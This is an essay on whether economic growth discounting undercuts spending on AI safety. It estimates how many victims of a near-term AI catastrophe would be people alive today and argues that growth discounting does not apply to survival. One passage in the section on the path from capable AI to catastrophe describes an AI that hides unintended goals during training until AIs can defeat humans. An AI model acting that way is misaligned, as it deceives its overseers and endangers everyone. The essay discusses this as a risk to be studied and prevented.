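# Near-term AI catastrophe as a risk to people alive today, and what that implies for discounting AI safety

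## Why might economic growth make safety spending a transfer to richer people?

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Governments, companies and donors pay for it now, mostly to prevent future harm. The worst outcome they hope to prevent is an AI catastrophe, an event caused by AI or its misuse that kills most or all people.

One objection to spending a lot on AI safety comes from economics. AI powerful enough to be dangerous may also make the economy grow very fast. People a few decades from now would then be far richer than people today, so spending money now for their benefit would transfer it from poorer people to richer ones. Economists' standard method gives less weight to benefits that go to richer people, and under very fast growth that weight falls almost to nothing. The usual reply is that an AI catastrophe may be only years away, in which case safety work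 mostly protects the people who pay for it, and protects their lives rather than their incomes.

### The Ramsey rule

An extra dollar adds less to the wellbeing of someone who already has many. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, compares money to apples: the first of the day is good for your health, the second makes a decent snack, and the third is dull. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where "utility" means wellbeing and "marginal" refers to the one extra dollar.

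Economists usually assume that an extra dollar adds wellbeing in proportion to 1/c^η, where c is the dollar value of what a person consumes in a year. The exponent η (eta), called the elasticity of marginal utility, sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. Someone twice as rich gets half as much wellbeing from the dollar if η = 1, and a quarter as much if η = 2.

Now let consumption per person grow steadily at a rate g, so that after t years it is e^(gt) times as high. An extra dollar then adds only e^(−ηgt) times the wellbeing it adds today. Suppose people also care less about wellbeing the later it comes, at a rate δ (delta) per year. That brings in another factor, e^(−δt). Multiply the two factors and a dollar in year t is worth e^(−(δ + ηg)t) of a dollar now. Its value shrinks each year at the rate

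**r = δ + ηg**

Economists call this the Ramsey rule because it grew out of the British mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on how much a nation should save. The formula itself does not appear in that paper, as Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. The ηg term is growth discounting, which gives a future dollar less weight because its recipient will be richer.

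The δ part, pure time preference, does not depend on wealth. It gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later, a practice Ramsey called "ethically indefensible". Most moral philosophers agree with him. Mogensen (2019) is a partial exception, arguing in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that a generation may favour its children over more distant descendants much as a parent favours a child. The best-known dispute over δ in climate economics is between William Nordhaus, who used 1.5% a year, and Nicholas Stern, who used 0.1%. Wellbeing a century from now keeps about 23% of its weight at Nordhaus's rate and 90% at Stern's. Wellbeing ten years from now keeps 86% or 99%, so the choice between these rates makes little difference for a danger that may arrive within a decade.

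Stern's 0.1% stood mainly for extinction risk rather than impatience. It was the yearly chance that humanity dies out from some outside cause, in which case the future benefits never arrive. Beard and Kaczmarek note that such a risk can be added to δ only if it is background risk, the part that the decision at hand does not affect. If a safety programme lowers the risk of extinction from an AI catastrophe, that reduction is the benefit being valued, and adding the same risk to δ would wrongly make the benefit count for less.

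There is also some confusion about what η measures, though the arithmetic is the same either way. It can be read as a fact about people, namely how quickly extra consumption stops making them better off. Mogensen reports that economists typically treat it as a measure of how much we mind inequality between people living at different times. Beard and Kaczmarek prefer to keep the two separate, because evidence can settle the first but not the second.

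Take η = 2 and no pure time preference. After ten years of 2% growth, people are about 1.22 times as rich as they are now, and an extra dollar counts for 1/1.22², or about 67 cents. After ten years of 30% growth they are about 13.8 times as rich, and the dollar counts for about half a cent. (At that speed it is safer to work from the income ratio than to put 30% straight into the rule. The rule assumes growth that compounds continuously, and would give a discount rate of 60% a year where the exact yearly figure is 69%.)

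Is 30% a sensible number? Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use it as their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, following an earlier definition of "explosive growth", and they warn that it is a rough approximation. Others assume much less. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, model an AI boom on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and there income per person grows by 4.1% a year in 2100, against 1.8% without AI. A model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) has growth rising from 2% to 11%. The choice matters a great deal:

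| Yearly growth | Income after ten years | Value of a dollar then, η = 1 | Value of a dollar then, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 times today's | 82 cents | 67 cents |
| 4.1% | 1.5 times | 67 cents | 45 cents |
| 11% | 2.8 times | 35 cents | 12 cents |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 7 cents | 0.5 cents |

### The transfer objection, from climate to AI

The claim that protecting the future takes from the poor to benefit the rich predates the worry about AI, and climate economists have argued over it for decades. In *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster*, Rendall (2011) asks whether drastic action on global warming would mean "robbing the poor to give to the rich". A Project Syndicate columnist reports critics' argument that $70 matters more to each person today than the $500 that climate action would save will matter to the richer people of 2100. With η = 2, this is true if the people of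 2100 are more than about 2.7 times as rich as we are.

The choice of discount rate can change policy a great deal. *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Climate Change to Our Children*, by Dietz, Groom and Pizer, describes a common formula under which it is worth giving up only 5 cents today for each dollar of benefit a hundred years from now, on the assumption that our descendants will be much better off. In the United States, the official estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide rose from $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term to $190 under Joe Biden, and the Cato Institute attributes much of the increase to discount rates.

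The economist Thomas Schelling made a related argument about cutting emissions. In his 1995 article "Intergenerational discounting", which Tol (2026) quotes at length in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling*, the people who pay for the cuts live in rich countries, and those who benefit are the descendants of people in poor countries. *Intergenerational and International Discounting* (Schelling, 2000) states explicitly that such a transfer runs from richer to poorer, so diminishing marginal utility is no reason to object to the transfer itself.

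Schelling objected that rich countries were being asked to give up a percent or two of national income for fifty years to help Indians, Chinese and Indonesians not yet born, when they would not give a tenth of that to those already alive, who were poorer and needed it more. In the economists' models, he wrote, "future Chinese we treat as part of the family", while living ones get nothing. If the aim is to help people in poor countries, climate policy should have to compete with direct aid. Tol finds that a dollar of aid reduces climate damage more than a dollar of emission cuts in some countries and circumstances, but not in all.

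AI-driven growth makes the objection harder to answer. With η = 2 and no pure time preference, 30% growth reduces the value of a dollar to 5 cents in under six years, compared with a century under the formula that Dietz and colleagues describe. It also closes the income gap that made Schelling's transfers run from rich to poor. According to the Project Syndicate column, average incomes are around $40,000 in the richest countries and below $6,000 in the poorer half of the world. Someone on $6,000 would need about 96 years to reach $40,000 at 2% growth, but only a little over seven at 30%. If that growth reaches everyone, almost anyone who benefits from today's spending will soon be richer than the people paying for it are now.

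Uncertainty about whether growth will be anything like 30% weakens the objection, but only up to a point. Suppose the odds are even between ten years of 30% growth and ten years of none. A dollar guaranteed to arrive at the end is then worth about 50 cents, because it keeps its full value if there is no growth. But safety spending helps only if AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, and in those cases AI probably also makes people rich. An objector can therefore insist on using the high growth rate that goes with powerful AI.

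Put this way, the transfer objection is hard to dismiss as selfish or short-sighted. It works even if δ is zero, so someone who thinks every generation matters equally can make it. It also appeals to concern for the worse off, because money for safety research could go to the very poor instead. There are proven ways to spend that money. Bed nets, largely paid for by foreign donors, are one of Tol's two main success stories, from a period when malaria deaths across Africa fell by half.

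A common retort is that the objectors do not live by their own principle. When Nordhaus defended a high η, Stern and a colleague replied (as quoted by Beard and Kaczmarek) that η = 3 would justify taking money from a wealthy person to give to someone with a fifth of the resources, even if over 99% of it were lost in the transfer. Did Nordhaus favour redistribution on that scale? The Project Syndicate columnist makes the same point about taxing the rich to help poor countries. This is a fair test of the objectors' sincerity, but it does not refute their objection. Someone who favours large transfers to today's poor can raise it consistently, and Schelling more or less held that position.

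The assumptions about growth are easier to dispute. The Ramsey rule treats everyone alive at a given date as one average person, which can mislead. In the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, where people differ from one another, the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero even though growth reaches 11%. This result concerns markets rather than ethics, but it gives reason not to infer the value of an extra dollar from the average growth rate. If the gains go to a few people, an extra dollar for everyone else may be worth nearly as much as it is now. Chow and colleagues also mention that extra money could stay valuable however rich people become, if new goods worth buying keep appearing.

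Growth can also increase future losses. In the model of Ye and colleagues, an AI boom on the scale of the Industrial Revolution lowers the best carbon price in the near term, as one might expect if richer descendants need less help. Later the boom raises the price, to $557 a ton in 2100 compared with $356 without AI, because a bigger economy emits more and suffers more damage. Growth discounting reduces the value of a fixed sum of money, but when the loss grows with the economy, discounting alone doesn't determine how much it is worth spending to prevent it.

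### The present-people reply

Defenders of safety spending can accept the arithmetic above but deny that it applies to their case. Many of them have short timelines, meaning they think AI able to cause a catastrophe will probably exist within about ten years. Forecasts vary widely, but if this one is right, most of the people in danger are already alive. The present-people reply is that these people are not a richer group of strangers, and that they stand to lose more than extra income.

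That reply answers the charge of unfairness by showing that the people who pay are also the people who benefit, but growth discounting still applies. Someone who pays into a pension gets the money back later, so the saving doesn't take from anyone else. However, if they expect to be 13.8 times richer in ten years, saving is a poor deal, because each dollar will be worth much less to them by then. Chow and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that people who foresee a boom will save less and so push interest rates up. They expect people who foresee extinction to save less too, because there would be no future to save for.

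A programme to stop an asteroid that would hit in 200 years would save lives, but not those of the people paying for it. If growth discounting does not apply to extinction, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues, then future people's wealth is no reason to let them die, though the people paying may still ask why they should be the ones to pay.

The two claims therefore need separate tests, and the full reply requires both to hold. Whether the payers benefit depends on when a catastrophe might come and how many of today's people would still be alive. Whether growth discounting applies depends on how the value of staying alive changes as people get richer, which cannot be inferred from forecasts of AI progress.

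Who benefits also matters politically. Tarsney considers the complaint that officials should not make their own citizens worse off for the sake of outsiders, and rejects it because citizens may consent to help others, and sometimes ought to. Even so, a policy is easier to defend if citizens would want it for themselves. Shulman and Thornley take this approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, arguing that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They say that one prominent longtermist argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this demands extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and that democratic governments cannot act on that conclusion.

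Any such case has to put a dollar value on survival, usually the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is based on what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, not on the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million and prevent one death on average. The VSL is then $10 million, roughly the figure used in US policy.

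The calculation also depends on whose lives it counts. A person-affecting view counts benefits and harms to particular people and gives no weight to creating extra happy people. In its narrowest form, it counts only people alive now. An impersonal view also counts the good lives that will exist only if humanity survives, and since there could be a vast number of them, they can outweigh everything else. The present-people reply is meant to work without counting those future lives. Opponents of slowing AI down can also focus on present people. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues against slowing AI down while treating AI risk as a threat to the eight billion people now alive, rather than to an astronomical number of future lives.

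## How many victims of a near-term AI catastrophe would be people alive today?

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone ten years from now, about 85% of the victims would be people alive today. The rest would be children born after today. Each further year of delay lowers the share alive today by a little more than one percentage point, to 72% after twenty years and 35% after fifty. Their share of the life-years lost falls faster, because those born later are younger and have more years left to live.

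The present-people reply therefore depends heavily on when the catastrophe happens. People alive today would make up nearly all the victims in the 2030s but much less than half in the 2070s. Forecasts of AI progress cover most of that range, though those made in 2026 tend towards the earlier dates.

### Counting people

The number of people alive today who will still be alive in 2036 is the population the world would have that year if all births stopped now. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, ran this calculation to see how soon humanity would die out. With no births after 2024, the world's population would fall from 8.06 billion to 6.54 billion by 2044, 4.52 billion by 2064 and 2.29 billion by 2084.

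The method estimates the share of people who survive by dividing the number in each age group by the number who were in the next younger group five years earlier. Between 2019 and 2024, that share was 92% for people who started in their early sixties and 87% for those who started in their late sixties. At those rates, about 304 million of the 380 million people now aged 60 to 64 should still be alive in ten years. Of the 668 million children now aged five to nine, all but about 6 million should live another ten years.

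By the same ratios, about 7.57 billion of the 8.30 billion people alive in July 2026 should still be alive in 2036. The 8.30 billion figure is a UN projection, which Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* breaks down by age.

The number of people born after today is easy to estimate because the number of small children in the world barely changes. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) reports UN projections of 645 million children under five in 2030 and 656 million in 2050. If 650 million children are added every five years and some of them die, there will be about 1.29 billion children under ten in 2036. People alive today would then make up 7.57 billion of the world's 8.87 billion people, or 85%. The same method gives 92% after five years, 72% after twenty, 60% after thirty and 35% after fifty.

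Liu's numbers allow a direct check of these figures. The UN expects 9.66 billion people in 2050, of whom 3.25 billion will be under 25. The remaining 66% were already alive in 2025, which matches the 66% that the survival ratios give at 25 years.

The survival ratios are slightly too low over longer periods because they come from years that include the COVID-19 pandemic and assume that death rates never improve. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that life expectancy will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. Szczepanski (2026), in *Two-Thirds of the World Doesn't Exist Yet*, a student paper on tobacco deaths, splits the UN's projections by date of birth. In that split, people born after 2024 become the majority in 2064, after 40 years, compared with about 38 years using the survival ratios.

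Birth rates are harder to predict than deaths, but over a few decades this uncertainty has little effect on the share of the population already alive today. Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100* reports the UN's 95% range for the 2050 population as 9.42 to 9.90 billion. Even if births account for all of that uncertainty, between 65% and 68% of the 2050 population would be people already alive in 2025.

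### Counting years of life

A headcount gives equal weight to the death of a baby and the death of an 85-year-old. Policy analysts often count life-years instead, the years each victim would otherwise have lived. At current death rates, a child under five can expect to live about 73 more years, someone in their early forties about 35, and someone in their early seventies about 12.

Counting life-years instead of deaths lowers the share of the loss that falls on people alive today. In 2036 they will have about 38 years left on average, while children born since 2026 will have about 71. People alive today will make up 85% of the population then, but would account for only 76% of the life-years lost. After thirty years, they will make up 60% of the population and have 39% of its remaining life-years.

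| Years from now | Share of people who are alive today | Their share of remaining life-years | Life-years they would lose, compared with a catastrophe now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 87% | 89% |
| 10 | 85% | 76% | 78% |
| 20 | 72% | 56% | 59% |
| 30 | 60% | 39% | 42% |
| 50 | 35% | 15% | 16% |

The last column is for readers who hold the narrowest person-affecting view, under which only losses to people alive today matter, however many people born later would also die. Today's people have less to lose each year as they age and die of other causes. They have about 365 billion life-years ahead of them now and will have about 152 billion in thirty years, so preventing a catastrophe then is worth less than half as much to them as preventing one now, before any discounting.

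The best-known calculation of this kind, Thornley's (2022) *Calculating expected American life-years saved by averting a catastrophe in 2033*, concerns Americans. It multiplies the projected US population of each age group and sex in 2033 by that group's remaining life expectancy. A boy under five counts for about 75 years, and a woman in her early eighties for just under nine. The total is 14.6 billion life-years. Excluding children under ten, who had not been born in 2023, leaves 11.5 billion, or 79% of the total.

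Shulman and Thornley updated this estimate for a catastrophe in 2035 and Americans alive in 2025, and got about 80%. They used the figure to argue that the US government should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if only living citizens count. It is slightly higher than the 76% for the world because Americans are older, with a median age of 38.7 compared with 31.1 worldwide. Counting each person equally, the American share would be about 88%.

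The method removes only young children, so it counts anyone who moves to the United States during the decade as an American alive today. These immigrants are alive today, but they live elsewhere and do not yet pay American taxes. The true share for present Americans is therefore somewhat below 80%.

A bigger uncertainty is how long people would live without a catastrophe. All of these figures use present-day life expectancy. If advanced AI led to much longer lives, a 60-year-old and a newborn might have a similar number of years left, and the share of lost life-years belonging to people alive today would rise towards their share of the victims. They would also have far more to lose and to gain.

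### Are the people alive today the people who pay?

The present-people reply works only if the victims also pay for the protection, and many people alive today pay nothing. About a third of the world's population is under 20. People who are 20 or older today will make up only 56% of the population in 2036 and 44% in 2046.

Many of the rest are the children of people who pay, and few parents would see protecting their child as a transfer to a stranger. But Europe and Northern America have about 14% of the world's people, and the United States alone about 4%. If rich countries fund most safety work, most of the living people it protects are foreigners who did not contribute.

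That complicates the reply but barely strengthens the transfer objection. Money that Americans spend to protect Nigerians or Indians in the 2030s mostly goes from richer people to poorer ones, unless growth makes those countries richer than today's United States within a few years. A national government can also count only the benefits to its own citizens, which is the purpose of the 80% figure.

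The share of victims who are alive today would vary widely by country. In Szczepanski's breakdown, people born after 2024 become the majority by 2048 in Sub-Saharan Africa but only after 2100 in China. The median age is 50.2 in Japan and 18.3 in Nigeria. In countries with older populations, people alive today remain the majority for longer, although they have fewer years left to live.

### When might dangerous AI arrive?

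Which row of the table applies depends on when AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe, not on demography. Forecasters rarely predict that date directly. They usually predict when AI will match or beat people at most kinds of work, which is a reasonable but imperfect proxy.

AI researchers have tended to give fairly late dates in large surveys. In the 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the combined forecast gave even odds by 2059 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers the same question in late 2023, and the date had moved to 2047. The forecast moved about twelve years earlier in a single year, which suggests that the researchers' opinions were not firm.

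The wording of the question matters even more. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, which is 69 years later than their date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply. It is hard to see why such AI would need that long to be able to do every job. Shulman and Thornley mention a similar problem with an earlier survey, where small changes in phrasing changed the answers by an implausible amount.

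They also give a reason to think the dates were too late. In August 2021 a group of forecasters predicted how well AI would do on four standard tests. By June 2022, results on two of the four fell outside the range that the combined forecast had given a 90% chance. Both large surveys also predate the advances of 2026, so they are best read as a record of what researchers expected at the time.

Individual forecasts from 2026 give earlier dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many AI researchers, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI will probably match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

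The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI will speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

Patel's and Erdil's dates are a decade apart, which is a large disagreement for AI policy but makes less difference to the present-people reply. Even in 2040, about 80% of the population will be people who are alive now, so someone who rejects short timelines in favour of Erdil's median can still accept most of the reply.

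### How likely is a catastrophe, and how bad?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). This personal estimate is the highest cited here from a researcher at a leading AI company. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so the estimate is about systems that do not exist yet.

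Estimates from a few years earlier were lower or covered a much longer period. Shulman and Thornley quote Toby Ord's figure of 10% over a hundred years, which combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of disaster if it arrives. They also quote Joseph Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% before 2070, which he raised in 2022 from about 5% a year earlier. At a constant rate, Ord's 10% over a century is about 1% per decade, so Hubinger's figure for the coming decade is about ten times as high.

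A 2022 forecasting tournament produced even lower estimates. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert who took part gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events) gave 0.38%.

These estimates measure different things. Ord and Carlsmith estimate existential risk, the risk of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. The researchers in the 2022 survey gave a median of 5% for human extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment". If AI took power and left everyone alive, people today would lose a great deal, but a count of victims or life-years would not measure that loss.

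The tournament also asked about a lower threshold, a disaster in which AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability at 12% and the median superforecaster at 2.1%, around four to six times their figures for extinction. Such a disaster would be the worst in history, with more than 800 million dead, but 10% is well below the threshold for an AI catastrophe as defined here. Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths is close to that definition.

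The share of victims who are people alive today depends little on whether a catastrophe kills everyone or only most people, provided the risk is about the same at every age, as Shulman and Thornley assume. If 5 billion people out of 9 billion died in 2036, about 85% of the dead would be people alive today. An engineered disease that was worst for the old would raise the share, and a famine that killed infants first would lower it.

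The probability of a catastrophe affects how much safety work is worth, but not who would die in a catastrophe on a given date. When forecasts conflict, though, it affects the estimated share of victims who are alive today, because people who expect AI soon often also expect it to be dangerous. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe, most likely about five years from now, and a forecast of a 3% chance, around 2060. If a catastrophe happens, it is more than three times as likely to be the early one. The expected share of victims alive today is then about 84%, compared with 74% from a simple average of the two dates' shares.

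### From capable AI to catastrophe

The catastrophe may come years after dangerous AI arrives. One reason Shulman and Thornley describe is that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend could behave well in training and hide those goals until AI systems were together strong enough to defeat any human response. Reaching that point might take a long time if AI first had to spread through the economy, or if it needed factories and robots to manage without people.

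The gap is fairly short in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. Superintelligent AI appears in late 2027 and, in the worse of the two endings, kills nearly everyone in 2030. A catastrophe could also come before the date that most surveys ask about, if someone used AI that is still far from matching the best experts in every field to help make a pathogen.

The table below combines the demographic shares with three dates for the arrival of capable AI. The short timeline uses Patel's date, the medium one uses Erdil's median, and the long one uses the 2022 survey's date. For each timeline, the table compares a catastrophe in the year of arrival with one equally likely at any time in the following ten years.

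| Timeline | Capable AI arrives | Victims alive today: catastrophe at once | Victims alive today: within ten years | Their share of life-years lost: at once | Their share of life-years lost: within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2030 | 94% | 87% | 90% | 78% |
| Medium | 2040 | 80% | 74% | 67% | 58% |
| Long | 2059 | 56% | 50% | 35% | 28% |

With the 2047 date from the later survey, a catastrophe on arrival gives 71% of victims and 54% of life-years.

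These rows assume that the arrival date is known, but no forecaster is certain of it. A median of 2040 leaves a 50% chance that AI arrives later, and the possibility of much later dates lowers the expected share. Because the headcount falls almost linearly for the first forty years, the share at the average date of catastrophe is close to the expected share. If the median is 2040 but the average is 2050, the expected share is about 67%, the share at 24 years, not the share at 14 years. On the other hand, the world may learn to control advanced AI as it gains experience, which would put more of the risk in the first years after arrival.

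Measured in life-years, people alive today would bear most of the loss from a catastrophe within about the next 23 years, until around 2050. They would still be a majority of the victims until the mid-2060s, but life-years better measure what they stand to lose, so the reply is much weaker for catastrophes more than about 25 years away. If the catastrophe came in forty years, people alive today would bear only about a quarter of the loss. Anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe that late would have to give weight to people born in the meantime, whose moral status is a separate question, or accept that the spending mostly benefits others.

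## Does growth discounting apply to survival?

Growth discounting seems to count against safety spending even when the people who pay for it are the people it protects, because anyone who lives through ten years of an AI boom will be rich by the end.

### Paying for a richer self

A 40-year-old American who spends $56,000 a year would spend about $772,000 a year after ten years of 30% annual growth. With η = 2, an extra dollar would then add only 1/190 of the wellbeing it adds now, so saving $1,000 today makes sense only if it returns at least $190,000, which almost no investment does.

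If safety spending bought future income, it would have to meet that standard too. The present-people reply therefore needs a reason for treating survival differently from income.

Toby Ord argues against applying growth discounting to extinction in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival. The Ramsey rule includes ηg because an extra dollar, or anything a dollar can easily buy, benefits a rich person less than a poor one. That reasoning does not cover avoiding extinction, so Ord sets ηg to zero for survival, which leaves only δ. He adds that "the richer people might be, the more they would benefit from avoiding ruin".

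The argument depends on the difference between a marginal loss and a total one. The elasticity η describes how much an extra dollar matters, and a rich person can easily do without that dollar, whereas death takes away all of a person's money and everything they could have used it for.

### A dollar and a year of life

To compare the two numerically, we need a formula for how good a year of life is. With η = 2, a common choice is u(c) = ū − 1/c, where c is the year's consumption, scaled so that today's level is 1. The constant ū (u-bar) is the level that wellbeing approaches as people get very rich. A person would be indifferent about adding a year with u = 0 to their life.

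Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives the figures needed to find ū. At $10 million for a life and $56,000 for a year's consumption, the 40 or so years the average American has left are worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption each. Since 1/c is 1 today, ū must be 5.5.

After the boom c is 13.8, and 1/c has shrunk from 1 to 0.07. A year of life is now worth 5.4, about a fifth more than before, while an extra dollar has lost more than 99% of its value. Other values of η change the sizes but not the direction:

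| η | Value of an extra dollar after the boom | Value of a year of life after the boom (4.5 today) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 cents | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 cents | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.04 cents | 5.0 |

Suppose the 40-year-old could reduce the chance of dying ten years from now by 1 in 10,000, and would have 30 years left to live at that point. With no growth and no pure time preference, that reduction is worth about $756 today. With the boom, it is worth about $910. A promise of $756 in cash in ten years would also be worth $756 today without growth, but only $4 with the boom.

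Jones also notes that AI-driven growth would make the rest of a person's life more valuable, but leaves this out of the main estimate to be conservative.

The formula is plainly wrong about people much poorer than the average American. It gives a negative value to any year lived on less than about $10,200, which would mean that most people in the poorer half of the world have lives not worth living. But Ord's conclusion doesn't depend on the formula, because it requires only that being richer doesn't make people worse off.

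### Can the value of life rise that fast?

The result looks odder in dollars. The dollar value of a year of life is the wellbeing it contains divided by the wellbeing that one dollar buys. In the example with η = 2, the boom raises the wellbeing in a year of life by a fifth and cuts the wellbeing a dollar buys to 1/190 of what it was. The dollar value therefore goes up about 230 times, and the value of a statistical life rises from $10 million to $2.3 billion. Someone spending $772,000 a year would pay about $231,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Few people who spend that much today would probably pay that.

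This is more a reason to doubt that η is as high as 2 than to doubt Ord. With η = 1, the value of a life rises to about $220 million, and the same person would pay $22,000, which is easier to believe. But an extra dollar after the boom is then worth 7 cents instead of half a cent, which makes the transfer objection weaker.

An objector can't consistently assume that dollars lose value quickly while the dollar value of life rises slowly. Suppose an analyst uses η = 2 but lets the value of a life rise only in line with income, to $138 million. A life saved in ten years is then worth about $725,000 in today's terms. The analyst has assumed, probably without noticing, that a year of life becomes 14 times less worth having as people get richer.

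Advanced AI might make people rich but miserable, for example by taking away work that gave their lives meaning. That would be a good reason to give those years of life less weight. But the discount would have to be based on evidence about how people live, because neither η nor the growth rate measures how miserable they are.

People who treat η as a measure of how much we mind inequality have a better objection. If helping the worse off matters more, an extra year for someone spending $772,000 might count for less than an extra year for someone spending $56,000. But this weight should depend on people's wellbeing, which rises much more slowly than their spending. If η = 1 describes how money affects wellbeing, the boom makes a year of life 58% better, which doesn't justify dividing its value by 190. Someone killed at 30 has also had a short life, which by most standards makes them badly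 off whatever they earned.

### How the British government discounts lives

Ord's argument closely resembles official practice in Britain. *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), issued in February by HM Treasury, the finance ministry, set a discount rate of 3.5% a year for most costs and benefits, but 1.5% for effects on health and life. The difference is ηg, with η = 1 and growth of 2%. The ministry left this term out for health because the wellbeing from extra years of life does not decline as incomes rise. At these rates, a year of life 30 years ahead keeps 64% of its weight, and a sum of money keeps 36%.

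By then the Treasury had commissioned an independent review of its discount rate, which reported in June. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended scrapping the separate health rate, though not because they thought it was wrong. They would convert each year's health benefits into money, then discount it like any other money. They report that if the money value of health rises by 2% a year, the result is materially the same as with the separate rate. The government has since lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

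The two methods agree only if the value of life keeps up with growth. If growth is 2% a year, failing to raise that value for a decade causes a modest error, but at 30% the error would be enormous. An analyst who kept the value of a life at $10 million and applied growth discounting with η = 2 would then value a life saved in ten years at about $53,000. Freeman and Groom advise against relying on standard discount rates for very large projects, partly because such projects may change the growth rate itself. They recommend working out the effects on people's welfare directly, which seems clearly appropriate for a programme to prevent an AI catastrophe.

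### Where discounting still applies

Removing ηg leaves pure time preference, which matters far more over centuries than within a lifetime. Ord notes in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* that at 1% a year, a rate economists often use, damage that begins in 500 years and lasts a billion years is less bad than one year of the same damage today. At that rate, the 30 years a 40-year-old would lose by dying at 50 instead of 80 keep 78% of their weight.

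People's own impatience may be a bigger problem. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, and were less patient about health than about money. At that rate, a benefit ten years away keeps less than 6% of its value. Someone that impatient would pay very little to be alive in 2036, so an appeal to self-interest may fail even where the reply is sound. But the experimental estimates vary widely, and governments use much lower rates.

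Some people alive today will die of other causes before any catastrophe comes, so preventing it would not help them. The earlier estimate, that today's people would have 78% as many life-years to lose in ten years as they have now, already includes those deaths. Adding the risk of individual death to the discount rate would count them twice. Freeman and Groom also recommend leaving individual mortality out of the government's rate.

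Growth discounting applies in full when the benefit is money. For example, an AI-assisted cyberattack might kill nobody but cost everyone a tenth of a year's consumption. After the boom, that tenth would be 13.8 times as many dollars as it is now, but with η = 2 each dollar would matter 1/190 as much. The attack would therefore do about a fourteenth of the harm it would do today. The transfer objection applies to a case for safety spending that rests on avoiding this sort of damage.

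A disaster that wiped out the gains of the boom, however, would leave the survivors poor again. If consumption fell back to today's level, an extra dollar would be worth as much as it is now. Freeman and Groom apply this reasoning to pandemic preparedness and similar programmes, which help most when society is doing badly. They recommend discounting such programmes at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

### Sending the bill to the richer self

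Growth discounting also affects when people should pay. If they could buy the same protection in ten years, they would do far better to wait, since spending $1,000 after the boom would reduce their wellbeing about as much as spending $5 now. Safety work often can't be delayed, because it has to be finished before the danger arrives, but a government can do the work now and pay for it later.

Freeman and Groom report that in June 2026 the British government could borrow for ten years at about 1.7% a year above inflation. For each £1,000 borrowed, it would repay about £1,184 in today's prices. After ten years of 30% growth, with η = 2, that repayment would hurt taxpayers about as much as losing £6 today. If the growth never came, they would have paid an ordinary rate of interest.

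When safety work is funded by borrowing, lenders still give up spending or other investments today, though they do so by choice and for a return. Chow and colleagues argue that interest rates would rise if markets began to expect a boom, so borrowing cheaply depends on acting before that happens. Even so, someone who objects to taking money from people while they are poorer than they will be later has an objection to taxing them now, which is weaker than an objection to paying for safety at all.

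### Does fear of extinction make people less willing to prevent it?

Growiec and Prettner argue that accepting a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction.

In the model, each year every person has a fixed chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a fixed chance M of going extinct. There is no other reason to discount. A selfish person gives wellbeing next year a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m), the chance of being alive to enjoy it, and it makes no difference to them whether they would die from an illness or in an extinction.

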